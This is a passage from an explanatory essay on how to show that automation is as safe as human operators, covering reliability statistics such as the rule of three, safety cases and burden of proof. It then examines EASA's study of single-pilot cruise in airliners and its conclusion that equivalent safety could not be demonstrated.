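| 10,000 | 99.98% | 99.91% |

A company can't tell which row it is in from its accident record alone. It also has to count the disturbances that ended without an accident, which few reporting systems do.

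### Dependence, severity and harm to workers

Process engineers already use a similar calculation, called layer of protection analysis. As Wen explains, they multiply the frequency of an initial fault by the probability that each safeguard fails. Wen gives typical failure rates of one in 100 for a control loop and one in 10 for an operator's response to an alarm. At those rates, 1,000 faults would lead to one accident with the operator and 10 without.

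As with any human backup, the operator prevents fewer accidents than this if the faults that make the control loop fail also confuse people. Wen complains that researchers usually study human error separately from failures of the automation, which makes the connection between them easy to miss.

The terms of the simple model can also affect each other. Operators who have less to do may start fewer accidents but lose the skill they need for recovery. A faulty sensor might cause the automation to start an accident and also prevent it from detecting the accident. The number of disturbances may also change when people leave, because crews repair small faults before they grow but also cause faults during maintenance.

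The model counts every accident as equal, which can be badly misleading. Suppose an accident started by people or automation kills two people on average, but a disturbance that nothing stops kills 50. The 10 accidents with people then kill 116, while the six with the better machine kill 252. If the first kind of accident killed 50 and the second killed two, removing people would cut deaths from 404 to 60.

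It also ignores who is at the site. If each accident on an offshore platform killed three crew members and nobody else, 10 accidents would kill 30 people, while 21 accidents on an empty platform would kill no one. Removing the crew would then save lives even though the machine was worse at preventing accidents, but there could be 21 oil spills instead of 10.

### The rule of three

Companies can often count disturbances fairly quickly. It takes much longer to measure how often the automation starts an accident or fails to stop one, because both should be rare. Often the best possible test result is that nothing went wrong, and companies can use a simple rule to turn that result into an upper limit on the failure rate.

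Suppose a system has the same small probability p of failing in each of n independent trials. The probability that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find a limit with 95% confidence, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it means that if nothing goes wrong in n trials, the failure rate is probably below 3/n.

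In the example, the operation is equally safe with or without people if the machine fails to stop 0.9% of disturbances. To show that it does at least this well, the machine would have to stop about 333 disturbances in a row (3/0.009). A simulator could produce that many familiar faults fairly quickly. Real disturbances occur once every 1,000 operations, so the company would need about 333,000 operations to encounter that many. Showing that the machine starts no more than one accident per million operations would take three million operations without such an accident.

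*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

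Even that assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers would need to see about 96 deaths to estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injury rates are much easier to test because injuries are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million miles without an injury would be enough.

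Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe by test-driving them before the public used them. Waymo's cars have since driven about 271 million miles without a human driver, but most of those miles came from running a taxi service, so most of this evidence arrived too late to inform the decision to let the public use the cars.

Airlines have a similar problem. Holbrook's figures give one serious accident for about every 629,000 flights, so a new system would have to complete almost 1.9 million flights without a serious accident to show that it was no worse. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would need more than five years to fly that many.

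### The limits of testing

Some safety targets are far stricter than this. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

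Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if all we know about a system is that it has run for some period without failing, it has only a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. For a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure, testers would first have to observe a billion hours without failure. This would take about 114,000 years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

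Repairing each fault as it appears helps less and less. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later repairs remove faults that rarely caused any. In one command and control system, the average time to the next failure became 3.6 times as long, but this took almost 12 times as much testing. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testers then need another long run to rule that out.

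A developer's good record doesn't solve the problem either. If a method has worked on all ten previous projects and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it fails on the next one is 1/12, or about 8%, which is far too high for a reactor. Engineers could have two teams write separate programs that check each other, but this helped less in experiments than they had hoped. Some inputs are difficult for everyone, so separate teams often make mistakes on the same ones.

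This shows that testers don't have enough time to tell a good enough system from one that is somewhat too dangerous, not that the software is dangerous. Crews have an advantage unrelated to skill, because their accident rate is already known from hundreds of millions of flights.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still defended their main conclusion but rejected the idea that the same numerical limit applies to every system. A nuclear protection system might need only a few lines of code, whereas air traffic control uses huge networks of programs. Faster computers had also made very long simulated tests practical, so the main doubt shifted from the number of tests to whether the test equipment would reliably recognise a failure.

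### Using evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian methods let them start with a degree of confidence, based on earlier evidence, and update it as results come in. But an assessor who has to describe that starting belief in full may add assumptions that nobody can justify.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use a cautious version in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. In their example, the assessor states how confident they are that a car meets its design goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. The calculation then uses the worst case for almost everything else. Here, the worst case is that a car that misses the goal would be only slightly more dangerous than a human driver, because such a car is the hardest to tell from a good one.

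Suppose the assessor starts with 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1 in the car's favour. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. On these assumptions, the odds double with every 64 million miles without a death, so the car needs 69 million such miles instead of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million.

The 90% therefore saves the company about 200 million miles of driving, so it needs strong evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of this evidence could come from a simple backup that brings the car to a safe stop and that engineers can check by conventional methods. They would also look at how often similar systems that passed the same checks proved free of dangerous faults.

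The calculation also assumes that each mile is independent of the others. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), this kind of assumption can give the most optimistic result that an assessor's beliefs allow. An assessor who doubts independence gains confidence from successful tests at first, but can lose confidence after a very long run of them, because a perfect run might mean the tests were too alike.

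Simple systems can avoid this problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% confident has no faults. In that case, more successful tests can't undermine confidence in its reliability. This is another reason emergency shutdown systems are easier to justify than large learning systems, which nobody could reasonably expect to be free of faults.

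### When the system or its surroundings change

Test results describe one version of a system in one set of conditions. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email discussion among safety engineers, Koopman (2025) called RAND's analysis dated, partly because every software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. Ladkin (2025) replied that neither the question nor the calculation was dated, and that aerospace researchers had reached the same result decades earlier. The calculation is still valid, but a company that updates its software every week may never drive one version far enough to use it.

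Zhao and colleagues calculated how much further driving an update could require if the old version had driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs none. With 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million more miles, and with 80% confidence, about 170 million. The 170 million miles exceed what the old version needed because the assessor had strong direct evidence that the old version met its design goal, but has only a comparison for the new one.

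The same figures apply when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Cummings gave the example of Cruise, which had expanded in San Francisco without training its cars enough on articulated buses. One of the cars crashed into a bus.

A system that keeps learning may never have a fixed version to test. Antonsen calls the difficulty of supervising such systems the verification paradox. He hopes that regulators will never let critical decision-making change without supervision, but in 2022 he thought they lacked the necessary rules, audit tools and expertise. He found it especially hard to see how they could supervise these systems under prescriptive regulation, which sets detailed requirements in advance.

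Even if a company stops the system from learning between tests, the plant will keep changing. Havtil warns that AI models may become less accurate as real conditions diverge from the data used to build them. For example, a model trained to predict failures in new pumps could do worse as the pumps wear out.

The records also need enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can stop a self-driving car from carrying out a dangerous plan. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records only that it failed, an assessor can't tell which happened, and even calculations meant to be cautious can be dangerously optimistic.

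Successes are hard to record too. If the monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulation. Researchers who count pilots' interventions face the same difficulty, so it affects estimates of recovery both with people and without them.

Since 2015, Norway's petroleum regulations have accounted for weak evidence by defining risk as the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them. Havtil therefore expects a company with limited knowledge of an AI system to show this in its risk assessment. If two systems have the same estimated accident rate, but one estimate comes from ten years of operation and the other from a month in a simulator, the second system counts as the greater risk.

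That is sensible, but the definition doesn't specify how to weigh uncertainty against the number of accidents. One option is to use upper limits instead of best guesses. A company whose automation has started no accidents in 300,000 operations might enter zero in the model. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 10 accidents per million operations, which is the same as the total rate with people. A company that wanted a lower number would have to collect more evidence.

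### Safety cases and acceptance tests

Companies in many high-risk industries collect such evidence in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. The UK began to require safety cases for offshore installations after the Piper Alpha disaster. A safety case for removing a crew might start with the claim that accidents won't become more common. It would then divide that claim into smaller ones about the accidents the automation starts, the disturbances it will meet and the share of those disturbances it can stop, and give the evidence and assumptions for each.

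Car makers have several standards to help with this. Salako and Muhammad explain that ISO 26262 covers hazards from faulty electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that have no fault but aren't good enough for the situation. UL 4600 provides a structure for examining the evidence behind safety claims about autonomous systems. Following a standard doesn't prove that the accident rate is low. A company that writes its own safety case also has an incentive to conclude that its system is safe, so regulators need enough expertise to look for what the case leaves out.

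The argument also has to stay up to date. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) works through an example in which new operating data lower the estimated reliability of a safeguard, pushing the calculated risk above the target even though nobody may have been harmed. A company that waited for an accident before revising its safety case would miss this warning.

A safety case also needs a standard to meet. The equivalent level of safety test requires the new operation to be at least as safe as the old one. European researchers have applied it to flying airliners with one pilot. In the simple model, the machine with 99.5% recovery would pass because it reduces accidents from 10 to 6, and the machine with 98% recovery would fail. The test is attractive because nobody has to decide how many accidents are acceptable in general.

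The comparison depends on a fair baseline. If a company has spent years cutting its crew and training, a machine can more easily beat its safety record. Koopman points out that developers of self-driving cars have an incentive to choose the human figures that make their results look best. He also warns that an overall accident rate can hide a transfer of risk. If 10 accidents that injured workers are replaced by 10 that injure neighbours, the total stays the same, but the neighbours have good reason to object.

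British safety law relies mainly on a different test, which requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. A company must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The machine with six accidents would not pass automatically. If a small remote team could stop two of the five disturbances the machine misses, the company would have to employ the team unless the cost was grossly disproportionate.

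This makes the British test stricter for a machine that is already better than people. It could be more lenient where a crew prevents very few accidents at enormous cost, because the company might argue that keeping the crew isn't reasonably practicable. That argument would fail the equivalence test. A regulator could use both tests, requiring a company first to match the old operation's safety and then to make any further improvements worth the cost.

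### Who should have to prove it?

Whichever test is chosen, the evidence will often be inconclusive, and the decision will then depend on who has the burden of proof. People stay in the operation if the company has it and are removed if the company's critics do.

In their statistical test, Kalra and Paddock assume that self-driving cars are at least as dangerous as human drivers unless the data show otherwise. They worry most about a false positive, in which the data make a dangerous car look safe.

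There are other reasons to put the burden on the company. It chose to make the change, will profit from it and holds most of the data, while passengers and neighbours usually have no way to test the system. The existing operation also has a known record, and an experienced crew is hard to bring back.

The best argument against a strict test is that it rejects many good machines. Under the rule of three, a car as safe as a human driver would have a 5% chance of completing the 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe would have about a 22% chance, and a car would need to be more than four times as safe to have an even chance of passing. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a machine is dangerous, and the present crew doesn't have to pass such a test. Where people have many accidents, rejecting the machine could lead to more deaths.

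The burden of proof should depend on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Waiting for proof can lead to many deaths on roads but few in aviation or nuclear power, so it seems reasonable to ask those two industries for much stronger proof. They can still accept evidence other than years of accident-free operation, since otherwise hardly any new system could pass.

Salako and Muhammad describe research on staged deployment, in which a company begins with limited use and expands as successful operation increases confidence. This works well if each failure is small. Automating one large chemical plant as a trial limits the number of places where a disaster could happen, but not how large it could be.

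For such a plant, a safer first stage is to let the automation choose actions without carrying them out or showing them to the operators. The company could then compare the automation's choices with the crew's during real disturbances. The company would still have to work out what the untried actions would have led to, and it might wait years for enough disturbances, but the crew would still be handling them.

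If the evidence is still inconclusive, statistics can't settle the matter. Littlewood and Strigini think that accepting a less demanding safety target is then properly a social and political decision about acceptable risk. Cummings similarly describes safety as a social agreement about how much risk is acceptable. The people who would be harmed should therefore have a say in the decision, and they need to know how much of the safety case rests on evidence and how much on confidence.

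## A test of the question: one pilot instead of two in an airliner

Europe's aviation regulator applied the equivalence test before anyone had removed a pilot. EU rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet, and of every other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. According to Travel Tomorrow, Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 to change this for large aircraft. One pilot would fly the cruise, the long middle part of the flight, while the other rested outside the cockpit. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing.

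The official name for this is extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), but "solo cruise" describes it better. EASA began work on rules that would allow it if it was at least as safe as flying with two pilots. The agency also commissioned a study, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, to assess whether it would meet that condition. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings the results together.

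### Why anyone wanted it

On the longest routes, airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so that crew members can take turns sleeping while two stay at the controls. If one pilot could fly the cruise alone, two might be enough for a whole flight that now needs three or four.

Airbus has put its case differently, saying that new tools would help crews organise their time in the cockpit better during the cruise, as The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit* reports. Supporters also argue that more chances to rest would make pilots less tired. Some airlines want to go further than solo cruise. FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* notes that Ryanair's chief executive, Michael O'Leary, would like a single pilot to fly the company's Boeing 737s.

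Any saving depends on a second set of rules, which limit how long pilots may fly and stay on duty. Zon and Roelen assumed these limits would not change, so they expected no economic benefit. Airlines would have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training and would get little back. The plan makes much more commercial sense if regulators also let two pilots work flights that now need three. But those pilots would be on duty for longer, and their fatigue might be worse than any the study examined.

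Solo cruise also keeps both pilots on board, so it can't be justified as a way to move people away from danger. The main reasons left are lower costs and better-rested pilots.

### How the researchers compared one pilot with two

The researchers first described how two pilots handle a flight now, using scenarios in four groups: coordinating the flight, controlling the aircraft's movement, managing its route, and dealing with contingencies such as a fire or an engine failure. They then considered what would change in each scenario if one pilot was asleep.

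They drew on literature reviews, interviews with industry, an online survey answered by about 6,300 pilots, and two simulator experiments. One used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and the effects of waking up. In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) evaluated the other, which put crews in an A350 simulator through normal flight and various failures. The resting pilot was away for up to 150 minutes. That included a 15-minute recovery period after waking, when he or she could not touch the controls or take part in decisions, and a briefing before the two pilots resumed work together.

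Airliners already fly at times with only one pilot awake. EASA's guidance allows a pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes during a quiet part of the flight, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. Solo cruise would extend this practice, so it is less radical than it sounds, but it would also make a lone pilot a routine part of the flight.

The study had two serious limitations. Few crews took part in the simulator experiments, so Zon and Roelen advise caution about some of the results. The manufacturers gave no details of several planned systems, including those for briefing a returning pilot and for detecting that a pilot was ill. The researchers could therefore describe what these systems would need to do, but couldn't assess whether they would meet those requirements.

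### Waking up in an emergency

People who have just woken think and react less well than usual, an effect called sleep inertia. Citing earlier research, Zon and Roelen say it can last up to 35 minutes. In the project's own experiment, the crews' performance showed no sign of it. They dealt with an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as when nobody had been resting.

This result slightly favours the manufacturers. The fire broke out after something else had already ended the second pilot's rest, so both pilots were in the cockpit, although the second had been awake for less than three minutes. A small experiment can also miss a real difference. Even if 20 crews had all handled the fire perfectly, by the rule of three we could only conclude that their failure rate was below about 15%.

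The planned return of a rested pilot also caused no particular problems, and lone pilots in the A320 experiment rated their workload as comfortable or lower. But when a pilot's rest ended early, crews said they found it hard to work as a team again. Most participants in the failure experiments also had trouble keeping to the recovery period. Several thought a fixed wait was unrealistic, especially if the captain was the one waiting.

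A fixed wait has no obvious good alternative. Pilots can't decide for themselves when they are fit to fly, because people who have just woken tend to overestimate how well they can perform. But some emergencies would end before the wait did. Air France 447 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected, so a captain who had to wait 15 minutes could not have acted in time.

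A sudden loss of cabin pressure allows even less time. At 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. Zon and Roelen assumed that a suitable aircraft would start descending by itself, but the sleeping pilot would still have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask. They couldn't tell whether 15 seconds would be enough.

### Noticing that a pilot is ill

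While one pilot sleeps, somebody or something else has to notice if the other can no longer fly. Sudden collapse is very rare. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites a rate of up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per 10 million flight hours. In the survey, however, pilots had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 hours, more than 40,000 times as often. The survey didn't define the term, and many of these cases were probably tiredness. Still, the comparison suggests that a pilot watching a colleague will usually be looking for drowsiness or confusion rather than unconsciousness.

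A 1971 study simulated subtle incapacitation in one pilot and found that the other took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds. Zon and Roelen use this as their benchmark. They argue that a monitoring system would have to detect incapacitation about as quickly for solo cruise to be as safe as cruise with two pilots.

Each available method detects only part of the problem:

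- An eye tracker can measure how long a pilot's eyelids stay closed, but poor light or sunglasses may confuse it.
- Software can look for illogical control inputs, but pilots make few inputs during the cruise, so a healthy pilot and an unconscious one can look the same to it for a long time.
- Sensors on the body can record the heart or brain, but Zon and Roelen expect pilots to reject anything so intrusive.
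- Cabin crew can look in every 15 minutes. If a pilot collapsed at a random moment between visits, the average delay would be 7.5 minutes, or five times the co-pilot's 90 seconds. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew at all.

A co-pilot may notice the other pilot sweating, closing their eyes, changing colour or choosing a strange setting, and can then ask about it. A vague or muddled answer is further evidence. The co-pilot applies general judgement to a task that sounds narrow, while the sensors have narrow capabilities. Zon and Roelen conclude that the equipment they identified can't match a co-pilot at this task.

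Manufacturers could fairly reply that a machine doesn't have to detect everything a person would, as long as it detects enough. Trains have long had devices that require the driver to keep responding. A button that a pilot had to press every minute would reveal an unconscious pilot sooner than the average co-pilot did in 1971. It might also distract the pilot or raise false alarms, and a confused pilot could probably still press it.

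A delay is also less dangerous during cruise than near the ground, because the autopilot can keep the aircraft stable. If the pilot is unconscious, the delay matters mainly when something else goes wrong in the same few minutes. An impaired pilot who is still making decisions is harder to protect against.

In US records from 1980 to 1989, pilots became incapacitated on 51 scheduled airline flights, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. There were 32 cases on charter and similar flights, and 32 people died, all in single-pilot operations. The fatal flights had no second pilot to take over, whereas solo cruise would have one asleep nearby. The figures are therefore better evidence against flying with only one pilot on board than against solo cruise.

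### Two and a half hours alone

In one A350 scenario, a lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to during a medical emergency in the cabin. The crew corrected the mistake only when the second pilot came back and the two worked through the decision together.

One mistake can't show how often lone pilots choose badly, and Zon and Roelen give no comparable figure for pairs. Two pilots can also miss the same thing, as the co-pilots of Air France 447 missed the stall warning. But almost all the participants in the failure experiments worried about losing the second pilot's checks, which normally catch many kinds of slip without anyone having to list them beforehand. A program could check that a runway is long enough, but it would have more trouble judging whether a sick passenger can wait another half-hour for a better hospital. Zon and Roelen think aircraft systems could check some predictable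 tasks, but they knew of no technology that could check every decision.

A lone pilot also has to judge when to ask for help. Pilots who expected the medical emergency to get worse, and woke their colleague early, had a lower workload than those who waited. Zon and Roelen could not write detailed criteria for this choice in many of the scenarios, because it depends on the flight and on the pilot's own condition, both of which a tired pilot may judge poorly.

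In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Pilots were also bored, as one would expect from Bainbridge's work on standby operators. The fatigue findings weaken the claim that solo cruise would reduce fatigue, since one pilot's rest may leave the other more tired. The researchers couldn't tell whether pilots would be better rested overall.

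Toilet breaks were also a problem. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits on average, but a solo period could last two and a half hours, and the pilot would have to stay strapped in throughout. A pilot who couldn't wait would have to hand control to someone who had just woken up.

### What the study concluded

Zon and Roelen concluded in June 2025 that an equivalent level of safety between solo cruise and cruise with a normal crew "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA states on its project page that, "within the limits of the research" and with the current cockpit design as the reference, equivalence "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated".

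Neither statement means that solo cruise is more dangerous, because the researchers didn't estimate an accident rate for either arrangement. They looked at what the second pilot does now and searched for something that would do it equally well. They found no adequate substitute for detecting incapacitation, checking decisions and coping with sleep inertia. Because the burden of proof was on those who wanted the change, this finding was enough to leave the two-pilot rule in place.

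The study could hardly have reached the opposite conclusion, because researchers can't give a manufacturer credit for a monitoring system when they don't know how it works. Its result is therefore strong evidence that nobody had made an adequate case by 2025, but much weaker evidence about what a redesigned cockpit could do.

Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* quotes the conclusion as applying to "one-pilot crew operations", which could easily mean whole flights with one pilot on board, but the simulator crews had tested only solo cruise. For whole flights, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck made a preliminary list of risks from the literature, the earlier work on solo cruise and experience with small aircraft. They also note that regulators allow single pilots in some small aircraft partly because a crash would kill fewer people.

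### How pilots and manufacturers read it

The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, called the result "a clear validation" of pilots' concerns but accepted that it was "not a final verdict", according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. Two months later, it joined the federations of transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) in a paper for the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization. The paper, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, quotes the researchers' conclusion accurately but then states that the risks are beyond tolerable levels, which the researchers had not concluded.

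The federations have a better argument about training. Thousands of experienced pilots are about to retire, and new pilots learn a lot by working beside them for whole flights. If new pilots spend the cruise alone or asleep, they will have fewer chances to learn this way. A simulator comparison of one pilot with two wouldn't detect this loss, because the loss would build up over years.

Juan-Carlos Lozano of the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots across Europe, told FLYER that the plan was "commercially driven" and didn't address a gap in safety. The unions have a commercial interest too, since smaller crews would mean fewer jobs. Lozano's point about motive still seems fair, because the manufacturers weren't proposing solo cruise to prevent a known type of accident. But the equivalence test doesn't assess motives, so it covers only part of what Antonsen wants industries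 to explain.

Airbus publicly supported solo cruise before the study ended, and TNW (2024) described the company as enthusiastic. Airbus could best answer the result by arguing that the researchers judged an idea meant for future cockpits by the standard of present ones. People at EASA had once been more optimistic even about existing aircraft. AviTrader (2023) reported an agency official's view that the most advanced types, such as the A350, would be suitable for solo cruise. After the study, Dubois wrote in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that projects such as Airbus's DragonFly, which develops advanced automation, were expected to remain at the research stage for some years.

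Passengers, who would have carried most of the risk, had little part in the discussion and were not among the groups consulted. Ferraiuolo's *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (2025) lists those groups as regulators, pilots, airlines, air traffic controllers, air navigation providers and manufacturers. The subject was so sensitive that EASA asked the project team in 2023 to stop promoting its website, and the team stayed away from public conferences, though EASA did publish the reports.

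### From solo cruise to the "smart cockpit"

In January 2025, before the study ended, EASA postponed its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). It then changed the purpose of the rulemaking task, which had begun under the title *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*. In EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026), the task is about the safe deployment of "smart cockpits", and its status at the end of October 2025 was "on hold".

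A smart cockpit would reduce pilots' workload, monitor their alertness, detect incapacitation and help prevent security threats. EASA wants airlines to use this technology with two pilots first, and will consider smaller crews only if it has proved beneficial there. This order is sensible because if a monitor misses a drowsy pilot, the colleague in the next seat can still notice, and the airline learns about a flaw in the monitor. The equipment might also make two-pilot flights safer, whether or not solo cruise is ever approved.

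Experience with two pilots would show how often a monitor agrees with a co-pilot, but not how a pilot behaves after two hours alone, or how well a crew works together after one of them has been asleep. Those questions would need separate tests, with many more crews than the European study had.

EASA is also preparing general rules for AI in aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency's June 2026 concept paper covers advanced automation for the first time, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. A second set of proposals will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. Such rules could give manufacturers a clearer way to get approval for a learning system, such as one that monitors pilots. An airline would still need a change to the two-pilot rule before it could leave one pilot alone for the cruise.
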